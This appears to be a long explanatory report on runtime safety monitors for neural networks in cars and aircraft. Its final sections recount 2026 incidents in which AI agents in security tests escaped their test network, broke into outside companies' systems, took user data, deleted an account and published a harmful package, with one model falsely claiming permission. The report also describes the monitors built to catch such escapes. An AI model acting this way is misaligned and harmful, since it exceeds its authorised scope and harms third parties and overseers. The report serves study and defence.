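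Later researchers have used the three measures but have not always scored monitors by consequences. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses them for a monitor based on fuzzy logic. Dario and colleagues applied them to single images in their runway test. They counted an image as dangerous if the network missed the runway or drew its outline too inaccurately, which does not show whether the aircraft would have landed safely. If one alarm were enough to abandon a landing, the true availability cost could be far higher than the share of images wrongly rejected, as it was for the car.

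### Small steering errors that add up

Researchers who test self-driving software had already found a similar gap between errors and consequences. In offline, or open-loop, testing, a network makes predictions about recorded images, and those predictions do not affect which images come next. In online, or closed-loop, testing, the network controls a car, usually in a simulator, so each decision changes the images that follow. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared the two in 50 simulated scenarios. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 90 scenarios and three networks that steer a car from camera images.

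An offline result counted as acceptable if the average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and an online result if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane.

| Network | Acceptable in both | Acceptable offline only | Acceptable online only | Unacceptable in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

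Offline and online tests disagreed in 46 to 63 per cent of scenarios, depending on the network. The car failed online in 74 of the 76 cases with a bad offline result, so a bad result was a reliable warning. In the other two, the road was too short for the car to drift far enough to fail. An acceptable offline result was only weak evidence that the car would pass online, because it still failed in 150 of 194 such cases, or 77 per cent, compared with 83 per cent of all cases.

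In one scenario, the steering error was below 1 degree in every image, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to small errors accumulating. They calculated that at 30 kilometres an hour, an error of 2.5 degrees moves the car about a metre sideways in 2.7 seconds. By the same arithmetic, a constant error of 1 degree would take about seven seconds to move it that far.

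The direction of the errors matters too. If they alternate between left and right, they largely cancel out, but if they all point left, the car leaves its lane. The average error in the offline test ignores direction, so it can be the same in both cases. A monitor that judges each prediction separately would have the same weakness. Tracking the car's position in its lane would work better.

An online test can take up to half an hour per scenario, so Ul Haq and colleagues looked for conditions in which an offline test would be enough. They ran more than 700 scenarios in about 350 hours and searched for rules based on factors such as weather and road shape. The best rule for predicting that the two tests would agree was right only 71 per cent of the time, and the rules differed from one network to another.

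*Mind the Gap!* (2021), a study of virtual and physical testing, likewise describes prediction error as a poor guide to performance on the road, because testers cannot trace how small errors lead to a failure. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella later repeated the comparison, with results more favourable to offline tests. They found that offline failures matched failures of the whole system, both in a simulator and on a small radio-controlled car, when they examined the stretch just before a failure, used similar-looking images and had accurate labels. Offline testing may therefore help explain a known failure, but a tester still looking for failures does not know which stretch of road to examine.

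### Newer driving benchmarks

Ul Haq and colleagues tested networks from a 2016 competition, but the gap between the two kinds of test has persisted with newer systems. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for recent systems that plan a car's path. They first compared each system's open-loop distance error with its closed-loop driving score. The error measures how far the planned path lies from the recorded one, and the score combines progress along a route with penalties for infractions.

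Across seven systems, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance error and driving score, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always goes with a better score and 0 would mean no relationship. But the seven pairs of figures they list give about −0.14. Neither value is statistically distinguishable from zero. UniAD had the smallest distance error but the second-lowest driving score.

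Open-loop tests can do better if they measure something closer to the consequences. The NAVSIM benchmark checks whether a planned four-second path would cause a collision or leave the road, and how much progress the car would make. Across eight systems, NAVSIM's overall score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes. This is encouraging, but eight systems is a small sample, and the researchers took the results from different papers instead of running the tests themselves.

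The progress score predicted the closed-loop score better than the collision-avoidance score did, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.45. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 for avoiding collisions in the open-loop test. These scores varied too little to predict much, so the lower correlation does not mean that collisions matter less.

SafeDrive had the best open-loop safety results and came third on the overall NAVSIM score, but it came only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the closed-loop result to penalties for driving too slowly. Their explanation is doubtful, because they also say that the version of Bench2Drive used for these figures reports slow driving separately from the driving score.

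In another version of the closed-loop test, slow driving does affect the score. Each instance multiplies the score by 0.7, and hitting a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.5. Two instances of slow driving therefore multiply it by 0.49, which lowers it slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does. A monitor that made a car more cautious could prevent an accident and still lower this score. Safety gain and availability cost avoid this problem by measuring the two effects separately.

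The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that open-loop results cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or the ability to recover from a mistake. Another survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), adds that open-loop tests often penalise a reasonable manoeuvre only because the human driver in the recording chose a different one. Closed-loop results are also limited, because they depend on the simulator and on the software that turns a planned path into steering and braking. The second survey therefore recommends testing with both real recordings and a simulation in which other road users react.

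## Monitors that estimate whether an error is dangerous

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when its neural network misses a pedestrian standing in its lane. How dangerous this error is depends mainly on how far ahead she is. If the car has speed v, reacts after r seconds and then brakes with a steady deceleration a, the distance it needs to stop is

d_stop = v × r + v² / 2a

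With r = 0.5 seconds and a = 6 metres per second squared, this comes to 26.25 metres. If the pedestrian is 60 metres ahead, the car has 33.75 metres to spare, which it covers in 2.25 seconds. At ten camera images a second, the network could miss her in 22 consecutive images and the car could still stop in time. If she is 20 metres ahead, the car will hit her even if the network detects her immediately. It should still brake, because that would cut the speed of impact to about 31 km/h.

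| Speed and road | Stopping distance | Time to spare at 60 metres | Time to spare at 20 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s, dry (a = 6) | 26.25 m | 2.25 s | None |
| 15 m/s, slippery (a = 3) | 45 m | 1 s | None |
| 10 m/s, dry | 13.3 m | 4.7 s | 0.7 s |
| 30 m/s, dry | 90 m | None | None |

The network makes the same mistake in all eight cases, so a monitor for wrong predictions has no basis for treating them differently. A monitor also needs the car's speed, braking ability and planned path to separate harmless misses from dangerous ones.

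### The fault-tolerant time interval

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions, has a similar deadline called the fault-tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020), which adapts the standard to connected devices, divides the available time into detection time, from the fault to its detection, and reaction time, from detection until the system is under control. Together they have to fit within the interval.

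The length of the interval depends on which event counts as hazardous. It makes more sense to end the interval at the last moment when full braking could prevent the collision than at the collision itself. Without braking, the car in the example would hit the pedestrian 60 metres ahead after 4 seconds. The last moment to brake comes at 2.75 seconds, which leaves 2.25 seconds for detection and 0.5 for reaction. Subtracting the 3 seconds the car needs to react and stop from the 4 seconds before the collision would leave only 1 second for detection. That limit is too strict because a braking car also takes longer to reach the pedestrian.

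Jones and colleagues report that engineers currently judge subjectively when a hazardous event starts. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, which combines distance, relative speed and acceleration with traffic, visibility and road conditions. Engineers choose a threshold for each combination of malfunction and driving situation, inject the fault and measure how long the score takes to cross the threshold. The shortest time for each hazard becomes its interval. Choosing the threshold is still a judgement, but other engineers can check it.

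The interval does not fully apply to machine learning, because ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers only malfunctions, and a network can miss a pedestrian while working as trained. The interval is also a minimum over many situations. If a pedestrian can appear 20 metres ahead, the minimum for a missed pedestrian is zero, and the car would have to treat every miss as urgent. A runtime monitor can avoid this by recalculating the time to spare for the current situation.

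### Marking dangerous errors in advance

Engineers can work out which errors would matter before a machine goes into use. Ferreira and colleagues describe how engineers do this for an ordinary factory robot. A hazard analysis produces an objective, such as not colliding with a human, and the engineers turn it into a rule about measurable quantities. In this case, the robot has to stop if its braking distance exceeds the distance to the nearest obstacle its laser detects, but engineers can't write such a simple rule for camera pixels.

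Ferreira and colleagues point to two methods that could help. One, by Dreossi and colleagues, looks for the states in which a model's error would make the whole system violate its formal specification. In their driving example, an obstacle detector's errors were a threat only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. For the pedestrian in the car's lane, the dangerous states are those in which she is closer to the car than d_stop.

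Salay and colleagues' method, Classification Failure Mode Effects Analysis, traces each possible confusion between labels to the resulting action and its severity. For example, an emergency braking system might stop for pedestrians but only slow down for other vehicles. If the network labels a pedestrian as a vehicle, the car may hit the pedestrian. If it labels a vehicle as a pedestrian, the car stops unnecessarily and someone may run into it from behind. A monitor could therefore use a stricter threshold for the first confusion than for the second.

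The analysis can also include how long an error lasts. *The missing link* (2021) examines a car approaching a stopped vehicle that its lidar network fails to detect. The tracking software keeps tracking the vehicle until the network has missed it nine times in a row, and five more misses are enough to cause a crash. A drive therefore counts as hazardous only if it has at least 14 misses, which need not be consecutive because some interrupted sequences are also dangerous.

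*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) connects such situations to a required error rate. If λ is the rate of missed objects, p_i the share of time the car spends in speed range i, and s_i the probability that a situation there is potentially dangerous, then

rate of vehicle failures = λ × Σ p_i × s_i

Suppose a car spends 80 per cent of its time at low speed, where a miss would matter in 2 per cent of situations, and the rest at high speed, where it would matter in 10 per cent. Weighting these percentages by time gives 0.036, so about one miss in 28 matters. More than half of those occur at high speed, although the car drives fast only a fifth of the time. The formula assumes that the network misses objects equally often at every speed, which the paper acknowledges may not be true.

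*Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, a keynote by Pasareanu (2024), described a way to derive a monitor from the safety requirement by formal analysis. Engineers replace the network with a simplified model of its possible outputs, either probabilistic or worst-case. Software then works out which conditions those outputs must meet to keep the whole system safe, and a monitor checks these conditions during operation. The result can be no more reliable than the simplified model.

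### A rule-based monitor that missed the hazards

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor from rules that a person can read. It predicts from the driving conditions whether an object detector will miss something. They trained it as follows:

1. They ran the detector on labelled street photographs and recorded whether it missed an object in each.
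2. They described the conditions of each photograph by weather, type of road, time of day, brightness, contrast, clearness and blur.
3. An algorithm grouped similar conditions around typical examples, with a degree of membership that falls with distance from the example. This gradual membership makes the rules "fuzzy".
4. For each group, it learned a rule that predicts whether the detector will miss something.

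The algorithm found ten groups and marked two as unreliable. One contained dark images of city streets on clear nights, and the other images of city streets on overcast days. An engineer can read the rules that define these groups, question them and exclude the conditions from the car's permitted use.

Salvi and colleagues then tested the monitor on about 2,300 other photographs and measured its safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. They first counted every missed object, and then only misses that could make the car hit a stopped vehicle ahead. The table gives the second result, with the safety gain as a share of the total hazard.

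| Monitor | Share of hazard removed | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 40% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes classifier | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 3% |

The abstract claims that the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than other monitors did, but it detected no hazardous misses. Salvi and colleagues argue that little hazard remained because they had already excluded the worst conditions. This is partly fair, since the photographs contained only about a dozen hazardous misses. A monitor that rejected 3 per cent of images at random would probably have detected none of them either. The other monitors also removed only about as much hazard as rejecting the same share of images at random would have. The figures are doubtful, because the total hazard should be the same for every monitor but ranges from 0.0038 to 0.0057.

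The fuzzy monitor raised an alarm on about 3.2 per cent of images under both scoring methods. Of those alarms, 55 per cent were justified when every missed object counted, but none were when only hazardous misses counted. Salvi and colleagues had trained the monitor to predict misses from weather and image quality. It had no information about where the missed object was or how fast the car was going, so it could not have learned to identify dangerous misses.

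Their safety argument also shows how far an error count can overstate the danger. They put the rate of hazardous misses at 0.23, assume a stopped vehicle every 500 metres and treat every hazardous miss as a crash. At their speed and frame rate, that would mean a crash about every 2 kilometres. They intended this estimate as a cautious upper limit, but it leaves out the tracker, which would bridge most short gaps in detection.

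### Comparing two versions of the scene

A monitor can also estimate the danger of each error as it occurs. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that perception failures are too frequent for a car to start a safety manoeuvre each time. Their method estimates how much a detected failure raises the risk of the car's planned motion:

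1. A separate detector reports that something is wrong, for instance that the radar has registered a vehicle that the camera missed.
2. The software builds a plausible alternative scene that includes the missing vehicle. If the radar cannot tell what the object is, there may be several alternatives.
3. A prediction network generates 1,000 possible futures for the scene as perceived and 1,000 for the alternative, assuming in both that the car follows its current plan.
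4. The software gives each future a cost, which is higher when a collision is closer. One version depends on the time to collision. With one other vehicle and no traffic violations, the cost is 0 if a collision is at least 3 seconds away, and 0.5 if it is 1.5 seconds away.
5. It compares the two sets of costs and raises an alarm if the alternative is much riskier.

For the comparison, let A be the cost of a future in the perceived scene and B the cost of one in the alternative. The threshold θ is the cost that a proportion p of the perceived futures do not exceed. The relative scenario risk is

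R(p) = P(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

This is the probability that the corrected scene is risky when the perceived scene looks normal. The software can sample each scene separately but cannot observe how A and B vary together. It therefore calculates the lowest value that R could have under any dependence between them. If v is the share of alternative futures with a cost of at most θ, then

R(p) ≥ 1 − min(p, v) / p

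If p is 0.95 and only 5 per cent of the alternative futures stay below the threshold, R is at least 0.947. If half of them stay below it, the lower limit on R is 0.474. Antonante and colleagues set the alarm at 0.9, so the second case would not trigger it, although the overlooked vehicle makes half of the possible futures unusually risky. That alarm level is high if the possible harm is a death and the fallback is gentle braking. The level should depend on how bad the harm would be and how bad it would be to stop, as the choice of fallback did after the Cruise collision.

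The rule also allows for sampling error. With p at 0.95 and 1,000 samples, it raises an alarm only if at least 944 of the alternative futures have a higher cost than the 989th-lowest cost in the perceived scene. With p at 0.99, the comparison would be with about the 1,029th-lowest of 1,000 costs, so the rule, taken literally, could never raise an alarm. The program presumably used the largest sample instead, but the mathematical guarantee does not cover this. The guarantee would require about 15,000 samples at that setting.

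### What the risk estimator detected

Antonante and colleagues designed 100 simulated driving scenarios, each with at least one perception failure. The perception system missed some objects, detected some that did not exist, and misjudged the size, speed or direction of others. In 24 scenarios, the failure led to a collision. The table compares their method with one based on the probability of collision and one that assumes all road users may steer towards each other. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

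| Method | Collisions detected, out of 24 | Needless alarms, out of 76 | Median warning before impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk, p = 0.90 | 23 | 19 | 3.60 s |
| Relative risk, p = 0.95 | 23 | 11 | 3.60 s |
| Relative risk, p = 0.99 | 22 | 5 | 3.03 s |
| Collision probability | 22 | 57 | 3.48 s |
| Worst-case behaviour | 23 | 71 | 5.75 s |

An alarm at every perception failure would have caused 76 needless stops. The relative-risk method reduced this to five while missing only two collisions. It did better than the collision-probability method because it responds only to the risk that the error adds. For example, if another car cuts in dangerously but the network has detected it correctly, a wrong speed estimate for a distant cyclist does not trigger an alarm, although the planner still has to respond to the car.

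The evidence is promising but limited. With only 24 collisions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 73 to 99 per cent. The researchers also assumed that the failure had already been identified, instead of running a real failure detector. They created the alternative scene by adding small random errors to the true one, for example about 20 centimetres in position. A real system would sometimes miss the failure or build the wrong alternative scene.

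Dangerous failures are also rarer on ordinary roads. If only one failure in 1,000 led to a collision and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, there would be about 70 needless alarms for each collision detected. That is far fewer than the 999 from raising an alarm at every failure, but perhaps still too many for emergency braking. The car could slow gently first and brake hard only if the risk remained high.

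### Switching to a trusted controller

Run-time assurance takes control from the network at the last safe moment, whatever caused the danger. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the common Simplex design, in which a complex controller runs the machine while a monitor checks for imminent violations of safety limits. If the monitor detects one, a switch transfers control to a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified. In Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter jets from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

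The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. It can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state, and keep the latest safe path ready in case the next simulation fails. For the car in the opening example, the backup is full braking. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, it should switch once the distance to an obstacle is less than 26.25 metres plus the 1.5 metres the car covers before the next check.

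Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes such a design for an aircraft taxiing on a runway. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centre line, and the steering follows this estimate. Three monitors estimate the same distance by conventional methods:

- The first calculates it from satellite navigation. Cofer prefers this monitor when its signal is good.
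- The second finds the centre line in camera images by detecting edges and patterns, and can correct the position that the satellite monitor uses.
- The third calculates movement from measured acceleration and is the last resort. Its errors build up quickly: a constant error of 0.05 metres per second squared puts the position wrong by 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and by 10 metres after 20.

A selector uses the monitor with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt, based on the aircraft's position and where it would come to rest if it stopped. Software generated both components from formal specifications, along with a proof that they meet those specifications. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data, but the system uses it only to decide when the aircraft can resume after slowing or stopping.

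The slow command reduces needless stops. Suppose an aircraft is heading 5 degrees away from the centre line, takes 1 second to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second, it drifts about 3 metres sideways before it stops, and at 5 metres per second about 1 metre. Slowing down also gives the network time to correct its estimate and the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty.

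Cofer tested the system with networks that the team had deliberately trained badly. The team trained one only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe in both cases. This shows that the design can work, but Cofer gives no rates of missed dangers or needless stops.

This design does not need to establish whether the network is wrong. A 2-metre error in its estimate does not trigger a halt if the aircraft stays within its limits, but a strong crosswind can trigger one even if the estimate is right. The monitor therefore also covers some accidents in which no component fails, if engineers have included the right limits, such as the remaining runway at Warsaw.

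### Controllers that learn their own behaviour

Some robots and aircraft use a learned policy, a network that turns sensor data or the machine's state directly into commands. The network may not output labels for the objects it detects, so a monitor can't check them. A Simplex monitor can still check the machine's position and speed. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) applies this idea to an autopilot that learned to fly in formation through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. The researchers used Leveson's accident model to identify the safety constraints, and a run-time assurance system kept the aircraft from colliding or leaving a permitted area.

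Building a provably safe backup can be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) therefore presents a version that guarantees safety even if engineers have verified neither the main controller nor the backup. In one test, imperfect neural networks flew 15 simulated F-16 fighters across a circle. The aircraft kept 1,500 feet apart with the monitor, but two collided in an example without it.

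NASA has flight-tested a related system. Ancel (2024) describes uncrewed aircraft for cities that carry a run-time assurance system separate from the uncertified autopilot. The system estimates risk during flight and can start a contingency manoeuvre automatically or through the pilot.

The most recent proposals extend the same design to machines that use foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of data. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) combines a learned controller with a runtime monitor, a verified backup and a switch. Testing supplies the monitor's thresholds and a list of known failures, and formal verification supplies the safety constraints. The paper is a research agenda, so it gives a reason to try the design on these machines but no evidence yet that it works. A robot that handles household objects, for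 instance, needs constraints on more than its position and speed, because a limit on its arm's speed will not stop it from slowly pouring boiling water over someone's hand.

### When the monitor has the same blind spot

All these methods need some knowledge of the surroundings, which may come from the network itself. The stopping-distance rule is useless if the only source for the distance to the pedestrian is the network that missed her. Antonante and colleagues' method has the same weakness, because it assumes that at least one part of the perception system was correct. If the camera and the radar both miss a vehicle, the software has no basis for adding it to the alternative scene.

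A second source of information can help a monitor catch objects that the network misses. Rahman and colleagues describe a method that compares the views from a pair of cameras. If the network detects an object in one view but not the other, the monitor treats this as a possible miss. A different kind of sensor offers more protection than a second camera, because glare or darkness may impair both cameras at once.

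Even different sensors can fail together. ISO gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. If both sensors drift in the same way, the comparison detects nothing. Suppose a camera misses 1 per cent of pedestrians and a radar misses 5 per cent. If these errors are independent, both sensors miss 1 pedestrian in 2,000. But if a tenth of the camera's misses come from heavy spray that also makes the radar miss the pedestrian, both miss about 1 in 690.

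Engineers could instead assume that anything the sensors have not ruled out may be there. This removes the dependence on correct detection but greatly reduces availability, as the 71 needless alarms of the worst-case method suggest. Dependence on detection is least of a problem for the aircraft on the runway, because satellite navigation and a map of the runway are enough to check its position. They would not reveal another vehicle on the runway, so the system protects only against leaving the centre line.

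### When the warning comes too late

A monitor that raises an alarm only when an error becomes dangerous leaves less time to react than one that raises it earlier. To stop before a stationary obstacle, a car needs a warning at least r + v/2a seconds before impact, where r is the reaction time, v the speed and a the braking deceleration. In the example, this is 1.75 seconds at 15 metres per second and 3 seconds at 30. Antonante and colleagues' best version gave a median warning of 3.03 seconds, which would usually be enough in the city. On a motorway, nearly half of the warnings could come too late for a full stop.

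Their software also took 0.29 seconds on average to calculate the risk, during which a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers more than 4 metres. The researchers expect a faster prediction network to reduce the delay considerably. They did not connect the alarm to the brakes, so the experiment does not show how many of the collisions the alarm would have prevented.

Engineers can answer part of the objection by adding the monitor's own delay and a safety margin to the stopping distance. They can also let weak early signs trigger a mild response. If fog makes the camera image unfamiliar, the car could slow from 15 to 10 metres per second, which cuts its stopping distance by about half, to 13.3 metres. The trip takes longer, but the car keeps moving and can now stop in time for a hazard that appears 20 metres ahead.

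No risk estimate can help if a child runs out from behind a van 5 metres ahead of a car travelling at full speed. The only protection is for the planner to make the car drive slowly past places where someone could be hidden, before any error has occurred.

### Recording errors that did no harm

A harmless error may come from a fault that later becomes dangerous. The blown fuses on the Therac-20 were an early sign of the fault that later killed patients on the Therac-25. Car engineers call a related problem a latent fault. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, from the chip maker Microchip, describes it as a fault that neither a safety mechanism nor the driver detects within a set time, and that does damage in combination with another fault.

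Suppose a car has two sensors, either of which is enough for safe driving, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking in any hour. If a mechanic replaces a broken sensor within the hour, the chance that both break in the same hour at some point in 1,000 hours is about 1 in 100,000. If nobody notices the first breakdown, the chance that both are broken after those 1,000 hours is about 1 in 110. The driver therefore doesn't need to stop on a motorway when the first sensor breaks, but should have it repaired that evening.

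A monitor can therefore record errors by one rule and act by another. The designs differ in how well they allow this:

| Design | What it can record | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Any error it has classified, if another component detects it | In the states marked as dangerous |
| Fuzzy rules | Conditions in which misses are likely | Whenever it predicts a miss, harmless or not |
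| Relative scenario risk | Every failure that the separate detector identifies | When the failure makes the planned motion much riskier |
| Taxiing monitors | The aircraft's position and each intervention | When the aircraft is, or would stop, too far from the centre line |

The relative-risk design most clearly separates identifying a failure, which its first component does, from deciding whether to respond, which its last component does. Antonante and colleagues do not describe a repair log, but the first component already produces the information a log would need, including which part of the system has failed and what the sensors measured.

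Cofer's design intervenes only when the aircraft is in danger, so it can miss a network that is getting steadily worse while the aircraft stays near the centre line. Engineers could fix this by recording the difference between the network's estimate and the satellite-based estimate throughout each journey. If the difference usually stays below half a metre but starts reaching 2 metres every afternoon, they can retrain the network before it causes a halt. Keeping this log does not affect when the design stops the aircraft.

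## AI agents that acted outside their test environment in 2026

A monitor can check how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line, but AI agents have no comparable limit to check. An agent is a language model that works on a task by sending commands to a computer, reading the results and choosing the next command. On 30 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that agents based on its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. It reported a fourth case in September. Anthropic had believed the tests were sealed off from the internet and had told the agents so in their instructions.

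### The exercise and the open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, which measure how well a model can hack. The agent receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine on a test network to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. The written instructions (the prompt) described the environment as a simulation without internet access but set no limits on where the agent could look for the flag.

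Another company, Irregular, had built the test environment. A misunderstanding between the two companies left its machines connected to the internet. The models also ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident and examines the first three in detail. The runs lasted from about 10 to 34 hours.

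| Model | Why it looked elsewhere | What it did to outsiders | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally made its target unreachable | Entered a system, changed settings and read one person's data | It used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It had not found the flag | Entered a company's system, downloaded user data and deleted an account | It lost access |
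| Mythos 5 | Its plan for reaching the flag involved a public software registry | Published a harmful package that ran on 15 systems, then entered a company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target had shut down after 24 hours | Entered a system and downloaded files | It recognised a real company and stopped |

The harm could have been greater, but the registry removed the package within an hour, and Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them.

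Anthropic started looking for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test. The office of US Representative Casar pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months. The Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January, went unnoticed for about seven months.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts. In July it searched 141,006 runs and found six that had reached outsiders, about 1 in 23,500. A random 1 per cent sample would have had a 6 per cent chance of including any of them. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious as these four.

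### Applying the definitions

The open connection was a fault in the test environment that stayed dormant as long as agents kept to the test network. In three of the four incidents, the agent looked outside that network after failing to reach its target or find the flag within it, so an exercise the agent could not complete was part of the activation pattern.

An agent that breaks into a machine inside a sealed test is doing its assigned task. The same command is a failure if the machine belongs to an outsider, so its classification depends on where the system boundary lies. The missing barrier between the test and outside machines resembles the Therac-25's missing interlocks, because in both cases nothing outside the software stopped a dangerous command from taking effect.

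The models' written reasoning also contained errors. Mythos 5's reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, and later steps built on that description. But an intrusion could occur without this error. Opus 4.7 attacked its target even though its reasoning had correctly identified the target as a real company.

### Set-up, situation or scope

At first, Anthropic mostly blamed the test set-up, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model. (The harness is the software that runs the agent.) There is good evidence for this. All four incidents happened in environments from the same partner, and Anthropic believes that none would have happened if those environments had been isolated. The early Opus 4.6 model tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command to do so did not work. When researchers replayed the internal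 research model's run and gave it a working way to give up, it gave up every time within four turns of losing its target.

The missing barrier can't be the whole explanation, though. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model also took unauthorised actions.

Models also behave differently from one another in the same set-up. In a simulated exercise that offered no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the software running the exercise was designed to provoke bad behaviour.

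Another explanation is that the agents were wrong about their situation, like the pilots and the software at Warsaw. In July, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had believed it was in a simulation. In September, the company concluded that it should not have made such strong claims from the model's statements alone. Its researchers had shown each result from the run, in isolation, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79 per cent of the results as likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly identified such signs for only about 1 per cent of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but what it had already written and done affected how it interpreted that evidence, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

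The agents may also have gone beyond what they were authorised to do. Opus 4.7 is the clearest case. When researchers paused its run and asked whether it had permission to access the company's system, it answered yes 75 per cent of the time. When they then asked who had given that permission, it answered every time that no one had.

The researchers compared these explanations by restarting models from points in the recorded runs, editing what the models had just read or written, and counting how often the models continued.

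| Model | What the researchers added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | Carried on about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the server was on the public internet | Never published the package by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was a long-established business | Acted against it in 67% of replays, compared with 69% without the record |
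| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, almost always only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | An instruction from the operator not to access it | 0% |
| Internal research model | A sentence in its reasoning that the company was real | Stopped in 100% of replays, compared with 5.5% without it |

How the internal research model understood its situation determined what it did. Permission changed what Opus 4.7 did, but further evidence that the company was real did not. The results for Mythos 5 are the most worrying. When signs of a real internet were added just before it committed to its plan, it reasoned that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as it did without them.

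In July, Anthropic suggested that newer models might respond better, because the newest of the three had stopped by itself. The 5.5 per cent figure also weakens that suggestion. In most replays, that model did not stop within ten actions, so the original outcome may have been luck.

The effects of training are further evidence that the models contributed to the incidents. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 on some tasks that rewarded it for accepting that it was blocked. The company released a version trained without those tasks, partly because employees found it more usable, and now considers that decision a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

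These explanations are compatible. A sealed network would have prevented all four intrusions, but the models' behaviour determined what they did once they had network access. The set-up best explains the Opus 4.6 incident, where the agent had tried to stop, and least explains the Mythos 5 incident. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents. METR's 5 November report on AI research at Anthropic is separate from that investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

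### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused its security tests while it added several layers of protection. It moved high-risk internal tests to more isolated environments and built a monitor that checks whether the agent is trying to escape or has unexpectedly reached the internet. If so, the monitor blocks the agent's command, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic also asked outside testers to run exercises without internet access by default, verify the isolation before every evaluation, and confirm that each exercise has a solution. Unsolvable exercises are a common reason for agents to look outside the test environment. The prompt must now state which targets and actions are allowed.

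A model may become less likely to follow a written limit as a run goes on. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when researchers reminded it of its scope immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The researchers added these reminders after the model had already chosen a course of action, so a limit stated at the start might work better. The result is still a reason to also enforce the limit by other means.

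### Reading the reasoning or the actions

An agent's written reasoning is an internal trace that the model produces before a command, and it has no effect on outsiders until the model acts. The agent's behaviour is the sequence of commands it issues. A monitor can read both before a command runs, so even one that reads only commands can intervene before anything leaves the test environment.

Anthropic tested several monitors on the recorded runs. One was an offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards. Another came from the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and checks each proposed action before it runs. The table shows the share of actions that each monitor would have flagged or blocked.

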